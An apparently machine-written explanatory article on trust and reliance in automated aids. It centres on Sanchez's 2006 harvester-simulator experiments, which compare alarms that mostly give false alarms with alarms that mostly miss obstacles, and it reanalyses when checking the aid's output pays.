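# How an automated partner's errors and the user's domain knowledge determine appropriate trust

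## What do trust, reliance and error type mean when a machine shares the work?

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that do part of a task for them. Much of it concerns automated aids, which detect, diagnose or advise while a person stays responsible for the outcome. Examples include collision warnings in cars, ice warnings in aircraft and obstacle detectors on farm machinery. All of these aids make mistakes, so their users have to decide, often many times an hour, whether to act on the aid's output or check for themselves first. How well they decide depends partly on the kind of mistake the aid tends to make, and perhaps also on how much they know about the work.

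A blind-spot monitor is a familiar case. Sensors scan the area beside and behind a car that the mirrors do not show, and a lamp, usually in the side mirror, lights up when another vehicle is there. A driver about to change lanes can go by the lamp alone or also glance over the shoulder. The Czech motoring site Auto.cz, in *Hlídání mrtvého úhlu má reálný dopad na nehodovost, ukazuje studie*, reports an Australian study of crashes from 2019 to 2023 in which blind-spot monitoring averted up to 15% of lane-change crashes. But the American motoring organisation AAA found instances in which a monitor gave no proper warning, or warned only when the approaching vehicle was a few feet away.

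### Four outcomes and a threshold

The blind spot either contains a vehicle or is empty, and the lamp is either lit or dark. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how any detector separates signals from background noise, has a name for each of these four combinations.

| | Vehicle in the blind spot | Blind spot empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Lamp lights** | Correct detection | False alarm |
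| **Lamp stays dark** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Drivers experience false alarms and misses quite differently. Sanchez (2006) points out in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* that a false alarm comes with a light or sound that draws attention to it, whereas a miss comes with no signal. A driver who does not look may never learn that a miss happened.

Real warnings do not always fit the table. If the lamp lights when the other car is already a few feet away, the warning strictly counts as a correct detection, though the driver may have no time to use it. Some experimenters have counted late warnings as misses and early ones as false alarms. Sanchez objects that a true miss is a failure to warn at all. The objection matters when comparing studies, because they may classify the same warning differently.

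Whether an aid makes more misses or more false alarms depends on how strong the evidence must be before it gives a warning. In the monitor, a lorry alongside gives a strong echo and an empty lane a weak one, but a motorcycle and a crash barrier may give echoes of much the same strength. The designer has to choose a threshold, called the criterion, above which the lamp lights. If the criterion is low enough to detect the motorcycle, the lamp also lights for the barrier, and raising it to prevent that false alarm means missing the motorcycle. Designers usually consider the consequences of each error when they choose. Sanchez gives the example of a detector for ice on an aircraft's wings, where a miss could mean a crash at take-off. Its designers would probably set it to sound at the slightest sign of ice and accept the false alarms.

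Sensitivity is a separate property. It describes how well the aid tells signal from noise, wherever the criterion lies. The usual measure is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(share of signals detected) − *z*(share of non-signals that set off an alarm)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A *d′* of zero means the aid performs at chance, and larger values mean less overlap between the evidence from signals and the evidence from noise.

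*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports an experiment in which people searched for mines with the help of an automated target recognition system. Each block had 100 trials, half of which contained a mine. The researchers changed the system's criterion between blocks but kept its sensitivity at a *d′* of about 2. The last two rows below follow from the experiment's counts.

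| In 100 trials | Higher criterion | Lower criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 39 | 45 |
| Misses | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Correct rejections | 44 | 38 |
| Reliability (all correct outputs) | 83% | 83% |
| "Mine" reports that were right | 39 of 45 (87%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |
| "No mine" reports that were right | 44 of 55 (80%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |

Lowering the criterion removed six misses and added six false alarms, so the system's reliability, the share of all events on which it was correct, stayed at 83%. At the higher setting, a report of a mine was more likely to be correct than a report of no mine, but at the lower setting it was less likely to be. A user who knew only the system's reliability could not have told which of its reports to check.

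The frequency of the event also matters, because when hazards are rare, many alarms are false even if the detector is fairly good. If only one trial in ten had held a mine, the same system at its lower criterion would have been right in about 29% of its alarms and nearly 99% of its "no mine" reports.

Better equipment can reduce both errors at once by raising sensitivity. According to Auto.cz, combining cameras with other sensors has made blind-spot monitors more accurate and eliminated "ghosts", warnings of obstacles that do not exist. In everyday speech, however, "sensitive" can also describe a system with a low criterion, one that reacts to weak evidence. *Allt fler missbrukar bilens säkerhetssystem*, from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, reports that an engineer at the British testing body Thatcham Research told reporters a Tesla's assistance system was more "sensitive" than the rules require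 and might irritate drivers into switching it off. He most likely meant that it had a low criterion.

Reliability also needs care because researchers compute it in different ways. Sanchez counts every event, including stretches in which nothing happened and the aid correctly stayed silent. Several earlier studies left those stretches out. A blind-spot monitor that stays silent for hours on an empty motorway is therefore scored as correct throughout under Sanchez's method, but has no score under the narrower one.

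### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

People say that a driver who never looks over the shoulder "trusts" the blind-spot monitor, but researchers distinguish the behavior, reliance, from the attitude, trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on trust between people and trust in machines, defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The driver would face no uncertainty if the monitor could not fail, and would not be vulnerable if the car were parked.

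Reliance is what the driver does. Lee and See use a chain from social psychology to separate it from trust, which is an attitude. Beliefs about the aid shape that attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but has no time to engage it, or finds that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. A driver who trusts the monitor completely may still glance over the shoulder out of habit, and one who doubts it may skip the glance in heavy traffic.

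A survey of American drivers illustrates the gap between trust and reliance. University of Iowa researchers questioned people who had recently bought a 2016 or 2017 model with driver-assistance features. According to AAA's *Drivers Rely Too Heavily on New Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2018), 84% trusted their blind-spot monitoring. Only about 25% of those with blind-spot monitoring or rear cross-traffic alert, which watches for traffic behind a reversing car, felt comfortable relying on the system without looking. The researchers asked drivers how they felt but did not observe their driving, so the survey did not measure reliance in the strict sense.

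Even specialists can easily lose the distinction between trust and reliance. Sanchez adopts Lee and See's definition of trust in the body of the dissertation, but the glossary describes trust as a willingness to use the automation, which is closer to an intention, and lists reliance as an objective proxy for trust. An experiment that uses reliance as a proxy for trust cannot show when the two differ.

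### Responding to an alarm and responding to silence

A blind-spot monitor can mislead a driver both when its lamp is lit and when it is dark, and the driver can respond differently to each state. Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, drew this distinction. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) tentatively presents it as a difference between two dimensions of trust. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) instead treats it as a difference between two forms of response, compliance and reliance. Compliance means doing what an alarm calls for. Reliance, in Meyer's sense, means taking no action while the warning system is silent.

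*Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) explains compliance and reliance with the example of a driver who starts to change lanes without looking. The driver complies by moving back when a warning comes, and relies on the warning system by completing the change when no warning comes. One would expect false alarms to weaken compliance, since they make alarms less believable, and misses to weaken reliance, though later experiments have questioned whether each type of error affects only one of these behaviors.

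Sanchez uses "reliance" differently, to mean agreeing with the aid without consulting any other source of information, whether the aid is signalling or silent. Looking for oneself is then "non-reliance". Sanchez departs from Meyer because Meyer's definition makes no allowance for checking, which is what doubtful users do in many settings. A driver who sees the lamp light, looks over the shoulder, finds a car there and stays in lane has complied in Meyer's terms, but has not relied on the aid in Sanchez's terms, because the driver checked.

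Researchers have not settled on one vocabulary. Three years after the dissertation, Mayer and colleagues, from the same university group, used Meyer's two terms, with "dependence" as the general term for both. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), a study of people steering ships with automated advice, uses "compliance" to mean following the advice, though no alarm is involved. A finding that some condition "reduced reliance" can therefore mean that people checked more often, or specifically that they stopped trusting the absence of an alarm.

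From here on, *checking* means looking at independent information before acting, and *reliance* means acting on an aid's output without checking. *Reliance on alarms* is reliance when the aid signals, and *reliance on silence* is reliance when it does not. If a study used one of these terms for a different measure, that difference affects how to interpret its result.

### When trust is appropriate

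People can trust a machine too much or too little, and judging which requires comparing their trust with what the machine can actually do. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted its automated navigation system too much. When the system malfunctioned, they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in paper mills trusted automated controllers too little, and lost much of the benefit by rejecting them.

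Lee and See call the match between trust and the aid's true capability *calibration*. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They add two finer requirements, *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution is the degree to which trust changes when capability changes. A user who trusts a poor aid and an excellent one almost equally has low resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the machine as a whole. Sanchez describes a collision warning that gives many false alarms in rain. Its user should check alarms in rain and act on them directly in dry weather, which a single overall level of trust would not allow.

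In practice, users match their behaviour to the aid's *perceived* capability, because they cannot observe its actual capability directly. Researchers often measure this perception by asking users to estimate how often the aid is right, and *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how accurate such estimates are. Perceived capability can differ from actual capability. In AAA's survey, about 80% of owners of blind-spot monitors either did not know the technology's limits or believed it had abilities it lacks, such as reliably detecting cyclists, pedestrians and vehicles passing at high speed.

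Sanchez treats appropriate trust and appropriate reliance as one idea, a match between perceived and actual capability. Separating them helps, because reliance should also depend on the stakes. A driver may correctly judge that an unlit warning lamp is right 99 times in 100 and still be unwise to change lanes without looking, because a glance takes a fraction of a second and the hundredth case is a collision. Where checking is slow and an error does little harm, the same reliability would justify skipping the check.

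### Knowing the work and knowing the machine

Two kinds of knowledge help a person judge an aid's output. *Domain knowledge* is knowledge of the work itself. An experienced driver knows where motorcycles tend to appear, how fast a gap closes and what a sideswipe does. *System knowledge* is knowledge of how the aid works and fails, such as knowing that many blind-spot monitors do not reliably detect bicycles. The owners in AAA's survey could presumably all drive, so most of them had domain knowledge but lacked system knowledge.

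There is no strong reason to expect domain knowledge and system knowledge to have the same effects. Domain knowledge helps users recognize an implausible output, check it quickly and understand the consequences of an error, while system knowledge helps them know when to expect an error.

Many studies measure neither one and instead compare people with more and fewer years of experience. These groups differ in knowledge, but also in age, habits, self-confidence and length of exposure to other machines. Lee and See report a study in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, which they attribute to the pilots' familiarity with automation rather than their knowledge of flying. A review of over-reliance in health care, PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, finds conflicting evidence on experience. Some of it suggests that reliance falls as people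 gain experience and confidence in their own decisions. The review treats familiarity with the technology separately.

The same difficulty arises in *What Determines Appropriate Trust of and Reliance on an Automated Collaborative System?* (2006), by Julian Sanchez, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers, psychologists at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The paper examines whether people use an aid differently when it mostly gives false alarms than when it mostly misses obstacles, and whether knowing the work makes a difference. Participants used a simulated harvester with an imperfect obstacle alarm. The knowledgeable users were young adults who had operated farm vehicles. Because modern harvesters are highly automated, these users brought experience of automation in general as well as of farming, though none had used this particular aid before.

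## What did the harvester experiment do, and how did error type change reliance?

Sanchez and colleagues presented the harvester study in Singapore in December 2006, at a conference on control, automation, robotics and vision. Rogers, in *Progress Report Summary*, lists the paper as a finalist for the best-paper award. Sanchez had completed a doctoral dissertation on the same subject earlier that year, with Fisk as advisor and Rogers on the committee. The dissertation describes two experiments on one simulator, the first with 20 young adults who had operated farm vehicles and the second with 120 people who had not. All the numbers here come from the dissertation or are calculated from its tables.

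The conference paper probably includes some of the same participants as the dissertation, because its subtitle mentions error type and domain knowledge, and the dissertation examines those two factors by comparing the young farmers with twenty of the young non-farmers. The second experiment was probably also published in a journal, eight years later. *Understanding reliance on automation* (Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues, 2014) describes sixty younger and sixty older adults who used a virtual harvesting combine, which matches the dissertation's second experiment in task and number of participants.

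### The simulator and its two tasks

For an hour, participants drove a simulated combine harvester and had to avoid hitting deer. The screen had three windows. The top window showed the view from the cab, but only while the participant held down the spacebar. The lower left window held the obstacle alarm, a white indicator that turned red and displayed "AVOID" for 15 seconds when the system detected a deer. The lower right window held a separate tracking task, which participants did by hand.

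A deer stayed in the field for 15 seconds, and the participant had to press the Enter key within that time to steer around it. When the indicator turned red, the participant could press Enter immediately or first hold down the spacebar to see whether there really was a deer. While the indicator stayed white, the participant could assume that the field was clear or look anyway.

In the tracking task, a small square kept drifting from the centre of a box towards one of its four sides, which it reached in 1.2 to 1.4 seconds. One press of the opposite arrow key sent it back to the centre, where it rested for a second or two before drifting again. The simulator accepted only one key at a time, so the arrow keys stopped working while the spacebar was held down to view the field, and every look interrupted the tracking. Looks lasted 0.87 seconds on average, so a well-timed look did no harm, but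 the square could reach the edge if it was already moving when the look began.

Participants tried to lose as few acres of crop as possible. They lost one acre for every 15 cumulative seconds the square spent at the edge of its box, and one acre for each mistake in avoiding deer.

| | Participant presses Enter | Participant does not press Enter |
|---|---|---|
| **Deer, alarm on** | Deer avoided | One acre lost |
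| **Deer, alarm off (miss)** | Deer avoided | One acre lost |
| **No deer, alarm on (false alarm)** | One acre lost | No loss |
| **No deer, alarm off** | One acre lost | No loss |

Participants lost an acre whether they acted on a false alarm or failed to catch a miss. Swerving for a deer that is not there would normally do little harm, so the experimenter told participants that a false alarm came from an obstacle beside the harvester's path, which the harvester would hit if it swerved.

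Sanchez made the costs of the errors equal so that any difference in behaviour would come from the kind of error. Earlier experiments had not cleanly separated the kind of error from its cost. Two of the driving-simulator studies that Sanchez reviews reported no payoffs at all. Lehto and colleagues (2000) charged drivers the same amount for an unsafe attempt to overtake as for a missed chance to overtake. But the version of their aid that gave no false alarms was also more reliable, at about 90% against about 70%, so the drivers may have been responding to its better overall performance.

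The simulator also made misses more noticeable than they often are in real vehicles. If a participant failed to press Enter while a deer was there, the word "COLLISION" appeared on the screen within seconds.

### Two versions of the alarm

The hour consisted of 240 events of 15 seconds each. In 179 of them there was no deer and the alarm correctly stayed silent, and in 50 it correctly signalled a deer. Ten events contained errors, either all false alarms or all misses depending on the group. The remaining event was an exception error, an error of the opposite kind, which came after all the others. In both versions, the alarm was therefore right in 229 of 240 events, a reliability of 95.4%.

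| | False-alarm group | Miss group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms | 10 | 1 |
| Misses | 1 | 10 |
| Correct rejections | 179 | 179 |
| Alarms that were right | 50 of 60 (83%) | 50 of 51 (98%) |
| Silent events that were right | 179 of 180 (99%) | 179 of 189 (95%) |

These counts come from the dissertation's main text. Its appendix schedule marks nine errors of the common kind, not ten, for the condition in which errors were spread over the whole session, so the true counts for that condition may differ slightly.

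The two versions differed mainly in their criterion. Their sensitivity, calculated from the counts, was similar, with a *d′* of about 3.7 in the false-alarm group and 3.5 in the miss group. The difference in criterion made the miss group's alarm much harder to supervise, even though each error carried the same penalty. A participant had to check 60 alarms in the hour to catch every false alarm, but 189 silent events to catch every miss.

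Sanchez kept the exception error until the end because of an earlier experiment. In 2004 J. D. Johnson, a master's student at the same university, had run a similar study in which people could check an aid's output against a pair of gauges. Each group saw a mixture of false alarms and misses, and Johnson found no significant difference in younger adults' overall reliance. When Sanchez plotted Johnson's data over time, the expected pattern seemed to be there, but the second error in the mostly-false-alarm condition had been a miss, which may have obscured it. In the harvester experiment, participants experienced only one kind of error for almost the whole time they were learning about the alarm.

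Participants had to learn from experience how the alarm erred, because the experimenter told them only that it was "very reliable, but not perfect". If someone asked how often it failed or which error was more likely, the experimenter claimed not to know. Both groups saw screenshots of all four possible outcomes and learned the consequences of each. They practised the tracking task for three minutes, the deer task for five and both together for another five. During the deer-only practice, the alarm made one false alarm and one miss, so participants could not tell which error would be common later.

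The second experiment, which provides the main evidence on error type, had sixty participants aged 18 to 24 and sixty aged 65 to 75. The younger participants were psychology students who received course credit, and the older ones lived in the Atlanta area and received $25. Sanchez excluded one additional older participant from the analysis for dozing off during the session. Half of each age group used the alarm that mostly gave false alarms, and half used the one that mostly missed deer. The errors occurred throughout the hour, only in the first half, or only in the second half, with ten people in each combination of age, error type and timing.

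### Checking alarms and checking silence

The main measure was the number of events in which a participant looked at the field at least once. Sanchez ignored further looks within the same event because people sometimes pressed the spacebar three or four times in quick succession when they were unsure whether they had seen a deer.

The simulator recorded each look, which is a more direct measure of where people were paying attention than most earlier researchers had. They had inferred it from how fast people drove or how well they did a second task. But when someone didn't look, the recordings don't show whether they trusted the silent alarm or were too busy with the square.

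Sanchez predicted that people would save effort by checking mainly where errors were likely, so the false-alarm group would check more alarms and the miss group would check more silent events. Both predictions held. The table lists these results and those for trust and tracking. *F* compares the variation between groups with the variation within groups, and *η²* is roughly the share of the variation that error type accounts for. The last column gives the average difference between the two groups, calculated from the dissertation's statistical tables.

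| Measure | Higher in | *F*(1, 108) | *η²* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events checked, of 240 | Miss group | 9.70 | .08 | 29 |
| Alarms checked | False-alarm group | 52.4 | .33 | 11 |
| Silent events checked | Miss group | 22.5 | .17 | 40 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | False-alarm group | 15.2 | .12 | 0.75 |
| Estimated reliability | No reliable difference | 1.26 | .01 | 2 points |
| Acres lost in tracking | Miss group | 7.6 | .07 | 1.3 |
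| Times the square reached the edge | Miss group | 10.6 | .09 | 19 |

Each of these differences, except the one in estimates of reliability, would arise less than 1% of the time if error type had no effect.

The miss group, whose alarm often missed deer, relied on silence less and on alarms more than the false-alarm group did. They made 40 more checks of silence and 11 fewer checks of alarms. The combined difference of about 29 more checked events is misleading by itself, because it could suggest that misses simply make people rely less on an aid. When Sanchez included every repeated look, the difference in total checks was no longer significant (*F* = 1.43).

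The result for alarms is weaker than it appears because Sanchez seems to have compared raw totals, although the false-alarm group had 60 alarms to check and the miss group had 51. If everyone had checked four alarms in five, the nine extra alarms would account for about seven checks of the observed difference of eleven. The effect size of .33 is therefore too high. The miss group also had nine extra silent events, but these can explain only a small part of a difference of 40 checks.

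Both effects also varied with when the errors occurred. The effect for alarms varied with age too. Older adults who encountered errors throughout the hour kept checking most alarms, whichever version they had.

### How the pattern developed in younger adults

Sanchez plotted the percentage of participants who checked each event to see whether people treated the two alarms differently from the start or learned to do so. Totals for the hour do not show this. The alarm plots include only correct detections, which both groups received, so the unequal number of alarms does not distort them.

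The table covers the twenty younger adults who encountered errors throughout the session, ten in each group. The percentages come from the straight lines Sanchez fitted to each half hour. These lines smooth over a good deal of scatter, so the values are approximate, and the value at the end of one half hour differs slightly from the value at the start of the next.

| Share who checked | Start | End of first half | Start of second half | End |
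|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarms: false-alarm group** | 99% | 76% | 77% | 83% |
| **Alarms: miss group** | 92% | 70% | 58% | 12% |
| **Silence: false-alarm group** | 96% | 18% | 22% | 31% |
| **Silence: miss group** | 83% | 67% | 65% | 65% |

At first almost everyone checked almost everything. Within half an hour, most of the false-alarm group had stopped checking while the alarm was silent, but about two-thirds of the miss group still checked. Both groups were still checking most alarms after 30 minutes. The miss group began to act on alarms without checking only in the second half. By the end, roughly one in ten people in that group were checking alarms, compared with about eight in ten in the false-alarm group.

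Sanchez compared the two groups' percentages with the rank-based Kruskal–Wallis test. For alarms, the difference was not significant in the first half hour (χ² = 2.17, *η²* = .04) but was large in the second (χ² = 30.16, *η²* = .62). For silence, it was significant in the first half hour (χ² = 19.25, *η²* = .11) and larger in the second (*η²* = .60). The dissertation gives the last χ² as 1108.08, probably a misprint for 108.08, which fits the effect size.

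These tests make the evidence look stronger than it is because they treat each 15-second event as a separate observation. Each group's events all came from the same ten people, so a few people with unusual habits could shift a whole series of points. For example, the younger adults who encountered errors only in the second half used a perfect alarm for the first 30 minutes, whichever group they were in. The two groups had no reason to behave differently during that time, yet the test found a significant difference in how often they checked when the alarm was silent (χ² = 20.54, *η²* = .12). That chance difference is as large as the one Sanchez found for silence in the first half hour among people who did encounter errors.

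The change in people's behaviour over the half hour is the stronger evidence that error type affected how they treated silence. Checking during silence fell by 78 percentage points in the false-alarm group but by only 16 in the miss group. The pattern was similar among the younger adults who met all their errors in the first half. In their first 30 minutes, the share who checked during silence fell from 63% to 7% with false alarms and from 92% to 70% with misses. For them, too, a difference in how they treated alarms appeared only in the second half hour.

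People learned to rely on silence sooner than on alarms. Sanchez suggests this is because a red warning catches the eye and prompts people to look, even when it has always been right. Results from the half hour with the perfect alarm give this some support. Checks of silence fell from 82% to 31% in one group and from 70% to 13% in the other, while checks of alarms fell only from 95% to 52% and from 82% to 59%.

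Other explanations are possible, however. Silent events were about three times as common as alarms, so people had more chances to learn about them and saved more effort by no longer checking them. Acting on an alarm also meant pressing a key, and the participant lost an acre if there was no deer, whereas believing the silence required no action. The experiment cannot separate these influences from the effect of a bright warning, because alarms and silence always differed in all of these ways.

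### Trust ratings

At the end of the hour, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the system and how far they could count on it to do its job. They also estimated its reliability as a percentage. Sanchez expected false alarms to lower trust and estimated reliability more than misses would, because false alarms are more noticeable and carried the same penalty in this task.

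Trust showed the opposite pattern, with the false-alarm group rating the system about three-quarters of a point higher than the miss group. Error type affected trust even though the two groups' estimates of the alarm's reliability did not differ significantly. Most participants thought the alarm was less reliable than it was.

One likely reason is that misses caused more trouble, even though each error carried the same penalty. The miss group made about three more mistakes in the deer task and spent about half a minute longer looking at the field. A false alarm prompted participants to check, and a quick look was enough to avoid the loss. A miss gave no such cue, so people either kept looking or found out from the collision message. Sanchez mentions extra workload as a possible reason people gave lower ratings to an aid that missed events in an earlier simulated-drone experiment. The same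 explanation fits here, but the harvester experiment did not test it, and some other studies have found that false alarms damage trust more.

People who checked more often when the system was silent tended to report less trust in it (*r* = −.34), but those who checked alarms more often tended to report slightly more (*r* = .20). The second correlation probably reflects the difference between the groups, since the false-alarm group both checked more alarms and gave higher ratings. It is not evidence that checking alarms made anyone trust the system. Still, it means a researcher could not have used these ratings to predict whether someone would check an alarm.

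The dissertation's results chapter and correlation table give a fairly strong correlation of .54 between trust and perceived reliability, but its discussion describes the relationship as not significant. The correlation table is the better source, though a correlation of that size leaves most of the variation in trust unexplained.

### Tracking

The miss group also did worse at keeping the square in its box. Their squares reached the edge about 19 more times in the hour, and they lost about 1.3 more acres this way, equivalent to 19 more seconds at the edge.

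Sanchez attributes this to how much of the session was silent. The alarm was off for at least three-quarters of the hour, and the miss group needed to look during that time. If participants looked once, for the average 0.87 seconds, at every event in which their group's common error could occur, they would spend about 52 seconds of the hour looking in the false-alarm group and about 164 seconds in the miss group. The arrow keys did not work during a look, so the miss group had many more interruptions in which the square could drift.

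The explanation is plausible, but it fits older adults better than younger ones. The square reached the edge more often only among older adults. Younger adults in the miss group also checked silence more often, yet their squares did not reach the edge significantly more often than those in the false-alarm group. Perhaps they were quick enough to check between the square's movements. Across all 120 participants, the number of events a person checked correlated only weakly with how often the square reached the edge (*r* = .15, not significant).

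Which type of error harms tracking more also depends on how often an alarm sounds. Sanchez argues that where alarms are frequent, false alarms would distract people more from other work than misses would. The harvester's alarm was on for no more than a quarter of the hour, so misses were the greater burden.

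## Was that reliance appropriate?

Sanchez concluded that participants had moved towards appropriate reliance, because they fitted their checking to the kind of error the alarm tended to make. That conclusion covers only the direction of the change. Whether they checked too little or too much also depends on how much harm an error does and how much time and attention a check takes.

### When a check is worth making

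If a look always reveals whether the aid is wrong, checking pays when

*chance that the current output is wrong* × *cost of the error* > *cost of a look*

The condition nearly held in the harvester experiments. Across both, Sanchez found only two occasions when someone looked at the field and still failed to notice a deer. Each error lost the participant one acre, as did 15 seconds with the square at the edge of its box, so both sides of the rule can be measured in seconds at the edge. Sanchez did not make this calculation, but it can be made from the counts in the dissertation.

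| Output | Chance that it is wrong | Checking pays if a look costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| **False-alarm group: alarm** | 10 in 60 (16.7%) | 2.5 seconds |
| **False-alarm group: silence** | 1 in 180 (0.6%) | 0.08 seconds |
| **Miss group: alarm** | 1 in 51 (2.0%) | 0.29 seconds |
| **Miss group: silence** | 10 in 189 (5.3%) | 0.79 seconds |

The alarm's overall reliability of 95.4% does not show these differences. A participant who knew only that figure would estimate a 4.6% chance of error for every output, and the limit would be 0.69 seconds each time.

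The counts include the exception error, which participants had not yet met when they decided whether to look. But they had no grounds for putting the chance of an error at zero, because they had seen one error of each kind during practice and knew that the alarm was imperfect. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives almost the same values as the table. By this rule, the chance that the next alarm is false is 1 in 52 after 50 correct alarms in a row, and the chance of a miss is 1 in 181 after 179 correct silences.

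### What a look cost

At worst, the square was already at the edge when a look began and stayed there until the look ended. The time lost to an average look was then about 0.87 seconds, plus the moment it took to find the square again.

At best, a look carried no penalty. After each correction the square stayed at the centre for at least a second, long enough for an average look, and then took at least another 1.2 seconds to reach the edge. A participant who recentred the square promptly would get several of these pauses in every 15-second event.

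Most people probably fell somewhere between these limits. Suppose, for illustration, that a participant takes half a second to react to the square and looks at random moments. The square would be drifting about a quarter of the time, and a look that began during a drift would leave the square at the edge for about a third of a second. The average loss would be roughly 0.08 seconds per look, and slower participants would lose more.

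If people lose little enough by checking, the kind of error an automated partner makes should hardly affect how often they check. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) reports an experiment with sixty students that fits this expectation. The students earned three minerals a second by keeping a cursor inside a moving box, while a tone signalled when a cart in a hidden window was ready. Responding to a ready cart earned 100 minerals. A two-second look lost them at most six minerals, so it was worthwhile whenever the chance of a ready cart exceeded 6%.

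The students used one of four aids with the same sensitivity but different criteria, ranging from one that detected 67% of ready carts with 3% false alarms to one that detected 91% with 15%. They opened the window after about 97% of tones whichever aid they had, and how often they looked without a tone did not differ detectably between aids either. Zuniga and colleagues suggest that the students ignored the aid's errors because looking carried no tangible penalty. The support for this is indirect because the researchers did not vary the penalty for looking. The students also had to open the window before they could respond, so they could not act on a tone without checking, and they received no feedback when the aid missed a cart.

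### How close participants came

The same figures give the acres a harvester participant would lose in an hour under four simple strategies. The lower number in each range applies if looks take no time away from the edge, and the higher number applies if each look takes away 0.87 seconds. Neither number includes other tracking mistakes.

| Strategy | False-alarm group | Miss group |
|---|---|---|
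| Never look | 11 | 11 |
| Check only alarms | 1 to 4.5 | 10 to 13 |
| Check only silence | 10 to 20.4 | 1 to 12 |
| Check everything | 0 to 13.9 | 0 to 13.9 |

No participant relied on the alarm for the whole hour, and every participant lost at least one acre. Sanchez describes the best strategy as an "optimal balance" between looking and tracking, and says it falls within a range that depends on each person's abilities.

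The table supports the claim that people's reliance became more appropriate. By the end of the hour, the younger adults who encountered errors throughout had learned to look mainly where errors were more likely, whichever alarm they had.

Participants in the false-alarm group clearly relied too much on the alarms. Leaving an alarm unchecked wasted an average of 2.5 seconds and saved less than one, so those who skipped about a sixth of these checks lost acres as a result. The miss group was probably also wrong to skip checking silent events, since checking them was worthwhile unless nearly every check came at the worst moment.

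It is harder to decide whether the miss group was right to stop checking alarms. If a look took 0.08 seconds, checking was still worthwhile, because leaving an alarm unchecked lost 0.29 seconds on average. But the total benefit of checking all 51 alarms was only one acre. A participant might reasonably have given up that acre to save the effort, which the score did not count.

The two groups' choices are also hard to reconcile. At the end of the hour, these younger adults checked about 31% of silent events in the false-alarm group but only 12% of alarms in the miss group, although the alarms were about three and a half times as likely to be wrong. If checking took the same effort in both groups, the alarms should have been checked at least as often. The difference may be due to chance, since each group had only ten people, or people may have noticed which output was less reliable without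 judging how unreliable it was.

The rule also casts doubt on Sanchez's suggestion that, because every look took time from the tracking task, older adults who kept checking alarms throughout the hour would have done better to rely on them. In the false-alarm group, relying on the alarms would have lost them about ten acres and saved at most three and a half, unless their looks were much longer than average. Sanchez could be right about the miss group, but only if each look took more than 0.29 seconds from an older adult's tracking.

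### The price of adapting

People who learn where errors usually occur often miss one that occurs elsewhere. After ten errors of one kind, each participant encountered a single exception error of the other kind. Across both experiments, participants caught 12.1% of the exception errors (17 of 140), compared with 54% of the others.

Error type may not explain all of that gap. The exception always came last, and people who used a perfect alarm for half an hour also checked less over time. Fatigue at the end of the hour probably isn't the whole explanation, because a third of the participants in the second experiment met the exception at minute 28.

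The 12.1% figure is also lower than the records of looking suggest. Twenty older adults in the miss group met their errors either throughout the session or in its first half. According to the dissertation's fitted lines, about nineteen of them were checking alarms around the time of the exceptional false alarm. If those nineteen had all acted on what they saw, they alone would have caught more than the 17 exception errors that the whole sample caught. Some may have pressed Enter before looking, or seen an empty field and followed the alarm anyway. Sanchez does not discuss the discrepancy, so the result is weak evidence of how far people had stopped looking.

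Failing to catch the exception does not in itself show poor judgement. Someone in the miss group had to check 51 alarms to be sure of catching one false alarm, and someone in the false-alarm group had to check 180 silent events to be sure of catching one miss. If making all those checks meant losing more than an acre in total, the better strategy was to accept the loss from the exception.

### Choosing a criterion when users adapt

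Designers who set an aid's criterion often count on the user to catch some of its errors. The harvester results suggest that users will help less where the designer has made errors rare.

Sanchez gives the example of an aircraft ice detector set to sound at the slightest sign of ice. Over time, the person monitoring it learns to question its alarms and accept its silence. That person is then less likely to notice the rare occasions when the detector misses ice.

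This does not mean that designers should raise the criterion. The number of uncaught misses is the number of misses multiplied by the share of silent events that the user leaves unchecked. At the end of the harvester session, the younger adults left about 35% of silent events unchecked in the miss group and 69% in the false-alarm group. At those rates, ten misses would leave about 3.5 uncaught in the miss group, and one miss would leave about 0.7 uncaught in the false-alarm group. Lowering the criterion cut the alarm's misses by 90% and the uncaught ones by about 80%, so reduced checking offset part of the benefit, but far from all. A change that halved the misses but doubled the share of silent events left unchecked would not reduce the number of uncaught misses.

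The stakes are much higher on an aircraft. If a crash is a million times worse than having to inspect the wings, inspecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of undetected ice exceeds one in a million. No crew could learn from experience whether it is that safe to rely on the absence of a warning, because a detector that missed ice once in ten thousand take-offs would seem perfect to almost everyone who used it. Crews could avoid leaving that judgement to habit by inspecting the wings in icy weather whether or not the warning has sounded.

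A low criterion also adds to the crew's workload. Sanchez advises designers not to expect people to attend to much else during an alarm when false alarms are common, because they will be busy checking it. He also warns against choosing a criterion from these behavioural findings without considering the consequences of each kind of error.

### Scoring reliance case by case

Sanchez judged whether reliance was appropriate mainly by how groups changed over an hour. Researchers who study AI advice now often score each decision separately. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. In most of them, people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer.

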